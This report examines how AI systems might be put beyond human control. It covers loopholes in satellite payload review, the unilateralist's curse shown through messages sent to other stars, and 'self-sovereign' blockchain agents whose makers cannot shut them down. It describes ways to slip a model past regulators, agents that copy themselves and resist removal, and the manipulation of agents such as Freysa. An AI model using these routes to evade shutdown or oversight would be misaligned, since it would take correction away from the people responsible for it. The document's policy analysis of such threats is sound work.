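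The omission itself is more serious. Under US law, anyone who knowingly and willfully conceals a material fact from the federal government can be imprisoned for up to five years. The Space Review argues that concealing the tardigrades would have taken a decision away from the regulators, whether or not they would have objected. But applicants at that time had to state a payload's size, weight, orbit, hazardous materials and intended operations, and no question covered living things. SpaceIL, which filled in the application, did not know about the tardigrades, and Spivack, who did, was not the applicant. A prosecution would have been difficult, and none has been reported.

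The disclosure rules have since become stricter. Applicants must now describe a payload's composition and any hosted payloads (items carried on someone else's spacecraft). The FAA's *Policy on Requiring Disclosure of Payload Contents* (2024) also requires a complete manifest of the contents. The FAA attributed this to the growing number and complexity of payloads and did not mention Beresheet. A complete manifest should reveal cargo like Beresheet's tardigrades, but only if the person who writes it knows the cargo is there.

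### What payload review covers now

The current rule is in the eCFR's *Payload review and determination*, part of a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations. Besides the composition and hosted payloads, an applicant must declare:

- the payload's function, dimensions and weight
- its owner and operator, and any foreign ownership
- hazardous, radioactive and explosive materials
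- its orbits, and the point at which the launch company gives up control of it
- its intended operations, expected lifespan and disposal
- any encryption of stored data and of transmissions

The FAA can also demand any other information it needs for its decision.

The FAA consults the Department of Defense about national security and the State Department about foreign policy and treaties. According to its guidance to applicants, it also generally consults other agencies, including NASA, the FCC, the Coast Guard, the Director of National Intelligence and three agencies that deal with nuclear material (FAA, 2023). The guidance does not list AI among the responsibilities of any of these agencies.

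The FAA can refuse a payload only if the applicant lacks a license that it needs from another agency, or if the launch would endanger public health and safety, property, US national security or foreign policy interests, or the country's international obligations. It must give its reasons in writing. According to The Space Review, officials start by assuming that they will approve a payload and that the applicant is telling the truth. They do sometimes refuse, however, and SpaceNews' *FAA rejects payload review for Momentus* (2021) reports that Momentus, a company building space tugs, missed its second launch opportunity because of a refusal.

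Under an older rule, the FAA did not review payloads regulated by the FCC or the Department of Commerce (FAA, 2019). It now exempts only the aspects of a payload that those agencies regulate. This change could matter for orbital data centers. The FCC regulates their radios but not their computing, so the FAA could argue that it has the authority to review the computing.

A House committee wrote in 1997, however, that the FAA may not regulate what a payload does in orbit after the launch is over. The agency therefore has to set any conditions on later behavior before launch. It learned this after letting Varda, a company that manufactures materials in orbit, launch a capsule in 2023 without a license to bring it back. An official said the agency would probably not allow this again, according to SpaceNews. The same reasoning could support asking an operator, before launch, how it will shut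 its computers down.

### An AI model on an approved computer

Suppose a company declares a satellite with 20 AI chips and lists its function as data processing. Officials would learn the satellite's weight, its orbit and whether its batteries might explode, but probably not which AI model it carries. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory card that weighs less than a gram.

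The FAA could argue that a "complete manifest" includes software, although its policy describes hosted payloads as "items" and seems to be about physical things. It could also use its power to demand further information to ask about the model, and refuse the launch if the Department of Defense saw a threat to national security. So the FAA probably has the legal authority to stop an extreme case. But it does not routinely ask about AI models, and none of the agencies it consults is responsible for judging the answer.

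Only the question about encryption concerns stored data. Officials use it to assess whether hackers could take over the spacecraft, and an applicant that uses the common standard AES-256 need only say so. Officials then know that the data is encrypted, but not what it contains. Encryption is sensible protection against hijacking, but it would also stop an inspector from reading the drive.

Even a thorough inspection would soon be out of date, because an operator could upload the 140-gigabyte model after launch. At 100 megabits per second, this would take a little over three hours of transmission. A satellite in low orbit is in view of any one ground station for only about ten minutes at a time, so the upload might take 19 passes over several days. A ban on uploads would make satellites less safe, because operators also send new software for purposes such as fixing security flaws.

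A spacecraft without a receiver must carry everything it will run at launch, apart from any software the AI system writes for itself. Reviewers would also see from the design documents that the receiver was missing. Payload review is therefore better suited to checking whether anyone will be able to command a spacecraft than to judging the model it carries. An applicant could still install a receiver and program the computer to ignore it, so officials would need to see a stop command work in a test.

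The Department of Commerce opened a pilot program in 2026 that certifies novel space activities, including orbital data centers. Mondaq reports that the program is voluntary and that a certificate has "no direct legal effect". If such a test were added to the program, an operator with something to hide could avoid it by not applying.

### Who could do it again

Customers who share a rocket are the most obvious candidates to launch something without permission. Swarm's next three satellites, which the FCC had approved, flew with 61 others on one SpaceX rocket, and no launch company can know every payload on such a flight as well as its owner does. After the Swarm affair, Spaceflight Industries promised to check its customers' licenses, and the launch company Rocket Lab said it would not carry unlicensed spacecraft. The FCC told launch companies to be ready to take unauthorized satellites off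 their rockets, according to *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch*. These checks make it harder to launch an unlicensed satellite, as Swarm did, but they do little to stop a customer from hiding something inside an approved item, as the Arch Mission Foundation did, because a license check would find nothing missing.

A launch company could also carry unauthorized cargo of its own. If it built the rocket, the satellite and the AI system itself, no outside contractor would be in a position to object. But it would risk losing the license its whole business depends on, which should deter most companies.

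The third possibility is to choose a permissive launching state. The FAA licenses launches from American soil and launches by US citizens elsewhere, and it reviews payloads only on those flights. Swarm's satellites flew on an Indian rocket, so FAA payload review did not apply. ARRL (2018), the American amateur radio association, relayed an IEEE Spectrum report that confusion and erratic enforcement at the FCC were driving satellite makers abroad.

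A firm that went abroad to avoid questions about AI would still face obstacles. Only about a dozen states can put a satellite into orbit, and each is liable for damage from what it launches. The firm's home government remains responsible for the firm's space activities under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, and exporting advanced chips may require a license. But these obstacles work only if some government looks closely. India had good reason to protect its reputation as a launch provider, yet it still launched Swarm's satellites. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 3)* raises the worse possibility that a state might use a private company to do what it would not do openly.

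### The price of acting first

Swarm's penalty was $225,000 per satellite. In the same year, the FCC imposed a $120 million fine over robocalls with faked numbers. *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* called Swarm's penalty "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior" and suggested that bad press was more likely to do so.

The company also lost a launch planned for April 2018, but it recovered quickly. The FCC approved three more satellites in September, and they were in orbit before the settlement was public. Swarm's application for a full constellation has a file number dated December 21, 2018, one day after the FCC announced the settlement. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2019) granted the application ten months later, and SpaceX bought Swarm in 2021. The FCC could have held a hearing on whether Swarm was fit to hold any license, which would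 have threatened the whole business, but it chose not to. It is hard to say whether Swarm came out ahead. It had test satellites in orbit almost 11 months before its first authorized ones, but it might have won approval sooner if it had waited and improved the tracking.

A fine deters someone who cares only about money if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. Swarm was very likely to get caught, because radar can detect a satellite. The Arch Mission Foundation might never have been caught if Spivack had kept quiet. An AI model hidden on an approved computer is closer to the Arch Mission case. If the gain is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the fine would have to be more than $20 million.

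The Space Review blamed both episodes on a few individuals more than on the rules, and recommended measures aimed at such people. That approach is reasonable for tardigrades but less reassuring where one launch could do great harm, since a few individuals would be enough to cause it, and a fine may not deter someone convinced of acting for humanity's benefit. The FCC had leverage over Swarm because the company needed its approval for every later satellite. It would not have that leverage over someone who wants to launch only one AI system.

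## Messages sent to other stars without consent

A fine does little to deter someone who needs to act only once, such as someone sending a radio message to another star. Nobody can recall the message once it is sent, and if a hostile civilization received it, everyone on Earth would bear the consequences. Astronomers call this practice METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) to distinguish it from SETI, the search for signals from others. Speculative Nonfiction counts 13 attempts to signal nearby stars, then invents the AI satellites in its thought experiment as a comparison for METI.

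### Who sent the messages

In 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send 1,679 bits toward M13, a star cluster 25,000 light-years away. The bits formed simple pictures, including a human figure, DNA and the solar system. The broadcast took less than three minutes, and *Colloquium* (2026), a review of radio astronomy at Arecibo, describes it as more a demonstration than an attempt at communication. According to Scientific American's *This Ain't Your Grandma's SETI*, Drake chose a distant target to reduce the risk that someone hostile was listening. Nobody outside his circle had a say in whether that precaution was good enough.

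Most later senders chose much closer targets:

| Sent | Message | Target | Who decided | First arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Arecibo message | M13, 25,000 light-years | Drake and the observatory | in about 25,000 years |
| 1983 | Message to Altair | Altair, 16.7 light-years | Two Japanese astronomers, with a comics magazine | 2000 |
| 1999, 2003 | Cosmic Call | Nine stars, 32 to 69 light-years | Team Encounter, a Texas startup | 2036 |
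| 2001 | Teen Age Message | Six stars, 46 to 68 light-years | The Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev and teenagers from four cities | 2047 |
| 2008 | Across the Universe, a Beatles song | Polaris, 433 light-years | NASA | 2439 |
| 2017, 2018 | Sónar Calling | Luyten's Star, 12.4 light-years | METI International, with a Catalan space institute | 2030 |

Team Encounter went out of business in 2004, and the first of its messages will not arrive until 2036. Nobody has reported a reply from Altair, but a prompt one could have reached Earth in 2017. Speculative Nonfiction therefore seems to be mistaken in giving 2036 as the earliest date for a reply to any message.

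*The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) found that earlier senders had not consulted other countries to any significant extent and had used different codes, some of which aliens would probably not understand. According to a critic's account published by the SETI League, the SETI Institute in California rejected a proposal by two of its researchers, Douglas Vakoch and Seth Shostak, to start powerful transmissions to nearby stars. So Vakoch founded METI International, the most recent sender in the table, to do it.

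### Rules for replying, but none for sending

Researchers have had written principles for contact since 1989. The current version is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (June 1, 2026). Under Principle 7, SETI researchers should respond to a confirmed detection by taking part in international consultations, held through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, about whether to reply and what to say. Until those consultations finish, "no reply should be sent."

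A footnote to the same principle excludes METI from the declaration, which does not cover messages sent before anyone has confirmed a signal. That exclusion applies to every message in the table. Under the declaration, an astronomer who detects a civilization should therefore wait for the United Nations before replying, but a startup that has detected nothing is free to send any message. The academy is a scientific association with no enforcement powers, so even compliance with the rule about replies is voluntary.

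Researchers know about this gap but have not agreed on how to address it. The academy's SETI committee drafted a supplementary text on replies in 1995, and *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) records that this text and the original protocol went to the UN's space committee in 2000. Centauri Dreams (2007) recounts that researchers then argued over whether the second protocol should cover first messages as well as replies. The science fiction writer David Brin and John Billingham, a former head of NASA's SETI program, resigned from the discussions. In *Shouting At the Cosmos*, Brin complains that the meetings were closed and apparently stage-managed. More than 350 researchers took part in the latest revision, according to the International Academy of Astronautics (2026), and the question is still open. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, finds no policy that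 guides or limits METI today.

### The case for asking first

In February 2015 a group of scientists and others called for a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anyone sends another message. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* reports that Brin and Elon Musk signed the call. The signatories argued that nobody can know how an alien civilization would react. One of them also objected on grounds of authority, saying in HuffPost that "nobody elected us."

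Most of these critics do not want silence forever. Brin says he has only ever objected to METI without consultation. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (2011) goes further and proposes a moratorium until there is an international consensus.

The worst case is that a message leads a hostile civilization to destroy life on Earth. *The Search for Technosignatures* summarizes a game-theory argument that the safest strategy for any civilization is to stay silent and attack the source of any signal it detects. But the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the danger of annihilation outweighs everything a civilization could gain from contact.

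The critics have a better argument that does not assume hostile aliens. Whoever transmits first speaks for humanity, at least for a while, and chooses what to say. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) points out that a successful SETI search would probably leave time for deliberation before anyone answered, whereas METI skips that deliberation. The senders also cannot take responsibility for the result if it comes centuries after their deaths.

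### The case for sending

Zaitsev, in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, wants to end what he calls the Great Silence, because if every civilization listens and none transmits, none will hear anything. Vakoch adds that other civilizations may already know about us and be waiting for us to transmit first. He accepts that proposals to transmit should be checked, and recommends peer review in *This Is Why Sending Messages to Aliens Might Be a Good Idea*.

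According to *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018), no amount of research can determine whether METI is dangerous, short of finding extraterrestrials. A moratorium "until we know more" would therefore last until SETI succeeds, which may never happen. People can still defend such a moratorium, but they should not present it as a pause for study.

The most common reply to critics is that it is too late to hide, because Earth has leaked radio, television and radar signals for decades. Brin considers these signals far too weak for anyone to detect between the stars. Shostak agrees that equipment like ours could not detect them from 100 light-years away, since it would need to be between 100 and one million times more sensitive. But he estimates that our sensitivity improves about a hundredfold per century, so a civilization one to three centuries ahead of us could detect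 them. Any civilization able to threaten us across such distances would presumably be at least that advanced.

Astronomers also send strong signals in their ordinary work. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) mentions that one researcher has transmitted for more than 85 hours over about 20 years, using a 450-kilowatt radar on a 70-meter dish. As with the Cosmic Call messages, nobody asked the world's permission for these transmissions. Cosmic Call used a dish of the same size but only 150 kilowatts. The radar's shorter wavelength also makes a tighter beam, so the signal at its center is about nine times as strong as Cosmic Call's.

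Centauri Dreams counters that a message aimed at a star is very different from leakage. A radar beam tracking an asteroid crosses any star behind it only briefly, while a METI transmitter stays on its target and sends an obviously artificial signal. The leakage argument is therefore strong for very advanced civilizations but weak for any that would notice an aimed message and miss the leakage.

It also weakens the case for sending. If the aliens already know about us, they learn from a message only that we want to talk. Vakoch thinks this could change how they behave, but the change could be for the worse. Many past messages may make no difference either way, because they were faint. *Whispering At The Stars* (Benford, 2017) questions whether anyone at Luyten's Star could detect the message sent there that year.

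### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nobody can settle whether METI is dangerous, the way people decide to do it is a reason to worry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when many people can each take a step alone, somebody will take harmful steps too often, even if all of them mean well.

Suppose that 20 groups each own a powerful transmitter, and that a certain message would in fact do more harm than good. None of them knows this. Each group estimates the message's value to humanity, and its estimate equals the true value plus a random error. It transmits if the estimate is positive. Let p be the probability that a group's error is large enough to make it transmit. The group then holds back with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all n groups hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the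 probability that at least one transmits is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 20 groups decide independently and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly sending a harmful message, the probability that at least one sends it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The probability is 23 percent with five groups and more than 99 percent with 100.

The value of p depends on how bad the act is compared with the errors people make in judging it. Bostrom and colleagues assume these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the act's true value is −1, each actor has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one, and with four actors the chance that at least one does so is about 50 percent. If the true value is −3, that chance is less than 3 percent even with 20 actors. The curse is therefore strongest for acts whose value is hard to judge, and METI is one of them.

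Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, and the average estimate may be quite accurate, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they would do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

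### Remedies and the problem of the veto

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias toward action. These people could first share their evidence and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. But they may not know who the others are, and well-informed people often still disagree.

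An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what the act is probably worth if everyone else has judged it more harshly. Careful bidders at auctions make a similar correction, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize. In the paper's numerical example, each of two actors should go ahead only if their own estimate of the value exceeds 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. Few people could calculate such a threshold for a real decision.

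The remaining remedy is for each person to defer to the group, whatever they privately believe. People might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote or, if they cannot vote, imagine how a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though nobody would accept it. American biologists decided as a group in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genes spliced together from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines.

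A vote among transmitter owners would favor sending, because people who thought METI was a bad idea never built transmitters. It would also leave out nearly everyone who bears the risk. Vakoch's peer review has a similar weakness. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous defended their work by citing internal reviews and reviewers with priorities close to their own.

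Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If 20 parties must all agree to a good act and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it 64 percent of the time. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to agree, at the same error rate, a good act would get through about once in 20,000 attempts. A moratorium that lasts until there is a worldwide consensus is therefore close to a permanent ban. Shostak has predicted that a worldwide discussion would end in such a ban. Brin answers in Cato Unbound's *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What’s Out There!* (2014) that if we were that kind of people we would not deserve contact, but this does not address how often a single mistaken objection would block a good act.

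A consultation rule that requires only a few independent approvals can remove most of the curse without giving every party a veto. In the example with 20 groups, suppose that any group that wants to transmit must find two others that independently agree. The chance that the harmful message goes out then falls from 64 percent to about 8 percent.

### Are the judgments really independent?

All of these figures assume that people make their mistakes separately. Real actors read the same papers and talk to each other, and Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas concede in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, that the actors' information is unlikely to be independent. If the 20 groups fell into four camps and all the groups in a camp made the same mistake, the probability of a harmful act would be 19 percent. If all 20 relied on one faulty analysis, it would be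 5 percent, the same as for a single actor.

METI's history looks more like the work of a few camps than of 20 separate judges. Zaitsev worked on several of the messages sent from the same Ukrainian dish, including Cosmic Call. But if all 20 groups trust the same faulty analysis, remedies such as a majority vote or two extra approvals will not catch the error. Reviewers therefore need to be people who would not make the applicant's mistake.

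Other departures from the model make the problem worse. METI enthusiasts seek out transmitters, so p is likely to be higher among people able to send than among scientists in general. A refusal may also not be final, as the founding of METI International shows. And more evidence would not resolve the part of the disagreement that is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for the chance of contact.

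*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online forum post, objects that people who defied the majority have often done great good, and warns that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may support this view. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably would not have. One commenter on the post suggests the sensible compromise of thinking unilaterally but acting multilaterally. Zaitsev and Vakoch could then argue for METI as loudly as they liked, as long as they did not transmit on their own authority.

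Armstrong thinks society usually keeps the curse under control. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does little harm, because later trials exist to catch the mistake. He thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He named future AI as an example of all three.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

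A METI sender, like someone who launches an AI system beyond reach, can act alone and cannot undo the act, and most of the people at risk have no say. In both cases, restricting access to transmitters or rockets beforehand could lower n in the formula, and a competent prior review could lower p. For METI, the scarcity of strong transmitters already keeps n low, as Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) observes. But Shuch (2015), in *Who Speaks for Earth?*, writes that many institutions, businesses and individuals can now afford the equipment.

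Developers can test an AI system before launch by running it on the ground for months and trying to make it misbehave, whereas nobody can test a message on aliens before sending it. Such tests can miss things, especially if the system behaves differently once it is out of reach, but they still provide evidence. The objection that a moratorium on METI could never end therefore does not apply to AI, because a government could delay a launch until the system had passed certain tests.

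An AI system may also give people much less time to prepare than a radio message does. The message sent to Luyten's Star in 2017 cannot bring an answer before 2042, but an AI system in low orbit with a working radio link could attack computers on the ground within seconds of starting up. The 2019 thought experiment leaves out this possibility because its program needs many years to "wake up".

The risk from METI also depends on whether other civilizations exist. Speculative Nonfiction uses an old estimate of 3,500 civilizations among 100 billion star systems, which gives a 1 in 29 million chance that a given star has one. For 13 targets, the chance is about 1 in 2 million. The estimate is little more than a guess, and the post adds that civilizations able to travel between stars would raise the odds. By contrast, people who launch an AI system have designed or chosen it, so they partly control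 the size of the risk. The post notes that human designers might build in ethical constraints, which nobody can do for aliens.

People who want to launch an AI system could borrow the argument about leakage and say that open-weight models are already everywhere, so one more makes no difference. That would be a fair point about a satellite running a model that anyone can download, but a poor one about a system more capable than any public model. Unlike with METI, a regulator could test the system against public models.

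## AI agents that no operator can switch off

Putting an AI system beyond human reach in space takes a rocket, but doing so on the ground may take only a few rented computers. An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects actions and ordinary software carries them out, such as making a payment or posting a message. Since 2024, developers have run agents on combinations of blockchains, sealed processors and rented machines, aiming to prevent any single party, including whoever started an agent, from shutting it down. Supporters call such agents "self-sovereign". Whether that label is accurate depends on what each agent still needs from companies that could refuse to supply it.

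### Who holds which power

An agent of this kind keeps its software and the secret key to its digital wallet inside a sealed processor. The processor sits in a machine that belongs to a stranger, who rents it out through a network that matches jobs with machines and pays the owners in tokens. Smart contracts handle the payments, and everything travels over the ordinary internet. Hu and Rong divide this arrangement into six layers. In each layer somebody has some power, but usually not enough to end the agent alone:

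| Layer | Who holds power | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables and data centers | Telecom companies, under national law | Cut off a customer or a region | Close every route |
| Internet protocols | Internet providers | Block known addresses | Read encrypted traffic |
| Blockchain | Thousands of validators, the computers that check transactions | Change the rules, if a large majority agrees | Halt a contract on one validator's decision |
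| Rental network | The machines' owners | Unplug a machine | See what a sealed job is doing |
| Sealed processor | The chip maker | Vouch that the seal is genuine | Enter a running processor from afar |
| Agent | Its own software, and anyone its design lets in | Spend its money and use its accounts | Run without the other layers |

Hu and Rong argue that responsibility disappears on the way up through these layers. A cable company is not responsible for what happens on a blockchain, and the owner of a rented machine can hardly be held responsible for a job that nobody can see from outside the processor.

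However, when Hu and Rong call an agent sovereign, they mean only that no single party can end it. Several parties acting together may still be able to, as the case of The DAO shows. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and in June 2016 an attacker drained much of its money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) notes that halting this one rogue contract required Ethereum's users to change the rules for the entire network. Some refused and kept the old version running as a separate currency. The change took about a month, and it worked only because the contract's own rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money in the meantime. An agent that was attacking computers would not be held back in this way while people organized a response.

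Infrastructural hardness, as Hu and Rong call it, is a matter of degree. An agent is harder to stop if it runs on many machines in many places, if it alone holds its keys, and if it has enough money to do without any one supplier. Hardness also rises if nobody can edit the code, if changing the network's rules requires wide agreement, and if earlier design choices are difficult to reverse. Hu and Rong offer no scale for measuring these properties or formula for combining them. That gap matters because an agent needs several layers at once. For example, even the best-sealed processor cannot prevent a social media company from suspending the account an agent uses to reach the public. Someone trying to stop an agent would therefore do best to target the least protected layer it needs.

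How hard an agent is to stop does not depend on how autonomous it is, so an inspector cannot tell from tests of a model's abilities whether people could stop an agent built on it. The inspector has to know where the agent runs and who holds its keys.

### Where ordinary law falls short

Suppose an agent sells worthless tokens to people in 30 countries. Hu and Rong, drawing on earlier work with Janna Tay, give four reasons why ordinary law would struggle with it:

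- **Territory:** the agent runs on a network that crosses borders, so no one country's law covers all of it.
- **Technology:** its design resists outside control, so a court order may have no effect on it.
- **Enforcement:** the police may find and punish the person who launched it while it goes on selling.
- **Accountability:** it is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, fine it or send it to prison.

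The point about territory is the weakest, since each of the 30 countries can prosecute fraud against its own residents, as it would if people abroad ran the scam. The lack of legal personhood is also not so unusual. A car is not a legal person either, and courts look for the people responsible for it. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study, quotes one developer as saying that their team was legally responsible for whatever its agent did because the team kept it running, even though it had not launched the agent's coin.

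Technology and enforcement pose more serious problems, because a court may have everyone responsible in front of it and still be unable to stop the harm. The case of Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where money came from, raised the question of whether a government can respond by imposing sanctions on the software itself. Controlling agents before they are deployed is also difficult, because networks that accept anyone's programs have no point at which a regulator could demand an assessment.

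An agent can also lose its owner by accident. Hu and Fangting point out that if the owner dies or loses the keys, the blockchain doesn't record the change and the agent keeps running. They call such agents feral. They wrote a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then looked for ways around it and concluded that an agent could formally comply by paying people to pose as its owner. A register of owners would still help with the many people who are just careless.

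### Truth Terminal, Freysa and Spore.fun

Truth Terminal, which Andy Ayrey created as performance art, posted absurd and provocative messages on the social media platform X from June 2024. It asked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in bitcoin. Fans then launched a token in its honor, which briefly reached a total value of $1 billion. X could easily have silenced Truth Terminal at any time by suspending its account. Ayrey considered voluntarily putting its assets into a charitable trust, which would have added human control through a board of trustees to guide Truth Terminal.

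Freysa could do far less. It guarded a pool of prize money that players tried to persuade it to pay out. Nobody could overrule its decisions, so the only way to change one was to persuade it, which a player did in November 2024. Hu and Rong regard its sovereignty as real but confined to the prize. A mistake could cost the players and organizers little beyond the pool. Limiting what an agent can do is therefore a useful safeguard when nobody can correct it.

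Of the three, Spore.fun comes closest to an agent that nobody can switch off. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes it as Marvin Tong's experiment in evolution. Tong is from Phala Network, which rents out sealed processors. Each agent issues its own token. Once an agent's tokens are worth $500,000 in total, it can "give birth" to two more agents, and token holders vote on what the new agents will be like. According to Hu and Rong, even the developers cannot end these agents or read their keys.

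A developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy*, which Hu and Rong both worked on, gave a different account. The developer said the team had added a kill switch that makes the server stop running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. The two accounts may be compatible if the developers cannot stop an agent on command but built in a rule that stops it automatically. Even so, the rule proves that the servers can stop an agent, and the developers chose falling market value as the trigger. An agent running a successful fraud would keep its market value and never trigger the switch.

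Developers can also give up control for a limited time. The agent tee_hee_he generated the passwords for its own X account and wallet inside a sealed processor, so no developer could act as the agent during the experiment. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) notes that the design included a timed release for recovering the passwords. The developers could therefore show that the agent was acting alone and still regain control later. A regulator could ask developers who omit such a timer to justify the omission.

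### What developers wanted and feared

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited participants by emailing known developers and asking for referrals. They also transcribed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum. One researcher sorted the material by theme and the others reviewed the results. Nearly everyone in the sample builds, funds or studies this technology, so the study helps explain developers' reasons but cannot show how common each view is or what the public thinks.

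The main motive was distrust of people who control other people's money. Someone who holds the keys to a fund can sell everything and disappear, and one participant said that investors trust an agent because it holds the keys itself. Another wanted proof that no developer had left a back door. Convenience was also a motive, since an agent can carry out a group's policy at night without waking anyone to approve a payment. To people with these aims, an off switch is a weakness, because whoever holds it could abuse it.

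Yet the same people worried about what they were building. Language models make mistakes, and nobody can correct them once a model is sealed in. One participant compared the result to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database." Another said it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and will not restart elsewhere. On Spore.fun, strangers flooded one agent's social media feed with false messages until it treated somebody else's token as its own. An agent that its developers cannot correct may therefore still be easy for outsiders to manipulate.

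Participants suggested partial remedies, such as human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions. Hu and colleagues see a dilemma, because every such safeguard brings back a person whom users have to trust. The dilemma is less acute if several people must agree to stop the agent, since one dishonest person could then do little.

### What could still stop them

Most current agents are easier to stop than their supporters claim. One developer told Hu and colleagues that most would fail if someone cut off their data feeds or access to outside software services. Five kinds of supplier have some control over these agents.

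An agent has to pay for its machines, so companies that handle money can put pressure on it. Hu and Fangting expect control to shift to the agent's dealings with these companies. Companies that issue stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) can freeze them, and websites can stop listing an agent's own token. Neither can freeze a blockchain's native currency, such as ether, in the agent's wallet. An agent could take years to run out of money. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention operating costs of about one dollar an hour for an agent on a cheap model. At that rate, Truth Terminal's $50,000 would last more than five and a half years. Hu and Fangting add that bankruptcy is reversible, since anyone could send the agent money decades later. To run again, the agent would also need a surviving copy of its software and a machine to run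 it on.

Agents still have difficulty earning enough to cover their running costs. In a 2025 test on freelance projects such as architectural design, a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent to a professional standard, according to Qu and colleagues. Agents have improved since then, so the figure is a poor guide to the future, but it fits the history of Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, whose money came from donors and speculators. The Automaton, a newer design from February 2026, stops when its balance reaches zero, according to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless. Developers who hope to profit also have a reason to keep some control over an agent's money. Qu and colleagues expect agents that share a wallet with their developer to appear before fully independent ones, and a developer can hinder an agent with a shared wallet by withdrawing the funds.

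The companies and individuals who host an agent can act much faster, because they can unplug the machine. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. An agent at the lowest level depends on a sponsor, who can end the program or revoke its passwords. At the second level, it pays its own way but still depends on a particular host. At the third, it can copy itself to new machines, and at the fourth, it can also change its own methods to get around countermeasures. To eliminate an agent that copies itself, hosts don't need to find every copy at once, but they must remove copies faster than new ones appear. If they remove a tenth of the copies each day, the agent survives only if each copy starts more than one new copy every ten days on average. However, the owner of a rented machine cannot see what a sealed job is doing, so somebody else has to work out which jobs to remove.

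Social media platforms such as X can suspend an agent's account within minutes. The agent keeps its wallet and software but loses its audience on that platform. This may also cut off the income of an agent that depends on speculators' attention, but it would make little difference to one that trades on an exchange without seeking an audience.

Chip makers can indirectly restrict these agents through remote attestation, in which a sealed processor proves to outsiders which program it is running. The proof depends on certificates from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer withdrew them, an agent already inside the processor would keep running, but it could no longer prove that nobody was tampering with it. Investors might leave, and a service that gives keys only to programs with valid proof would withhold the keys the agent needs to restart elsewhere. Withdrawing certificates for a whole type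 of chip would also hurt banks, hospitals and others that use sealed processors to protect their records.

A stronger measure would be to build control into the chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid operating license. A government or manufacturer could then stop an agent by letting the license expire, if it knew which chips the agent was using. The think tank says that the existing technology would have to be made harder to circumvent, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to adopt it together. The licensing requirement would not affect chips already sold without the feature.

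The companies that supply AI models may have the most direct control over an agent. If an agent sends each decision to a model on a company's servers, the company can stop it from making decisions by closing its account. Developers can avoid this dependence by using an open-weight model.

### Models that no supplier can withdraw

A developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot take it back, because other people keep the copies they have downloaded. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that users can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and can switch off any other safeguards. If somebody discovers a flaw, the developer cannot correct it in downloaded copies.

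Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) that once open-weight models are good enough to run agents, the ability to control agents through companies' own platforms "drops to zero". He adds that agents would then spread according to the available computing power. This qualification is important because a large model needs expensive chips, and the owners of those chips can still refuse to run it even when the model's supplier can no longer control the agent.

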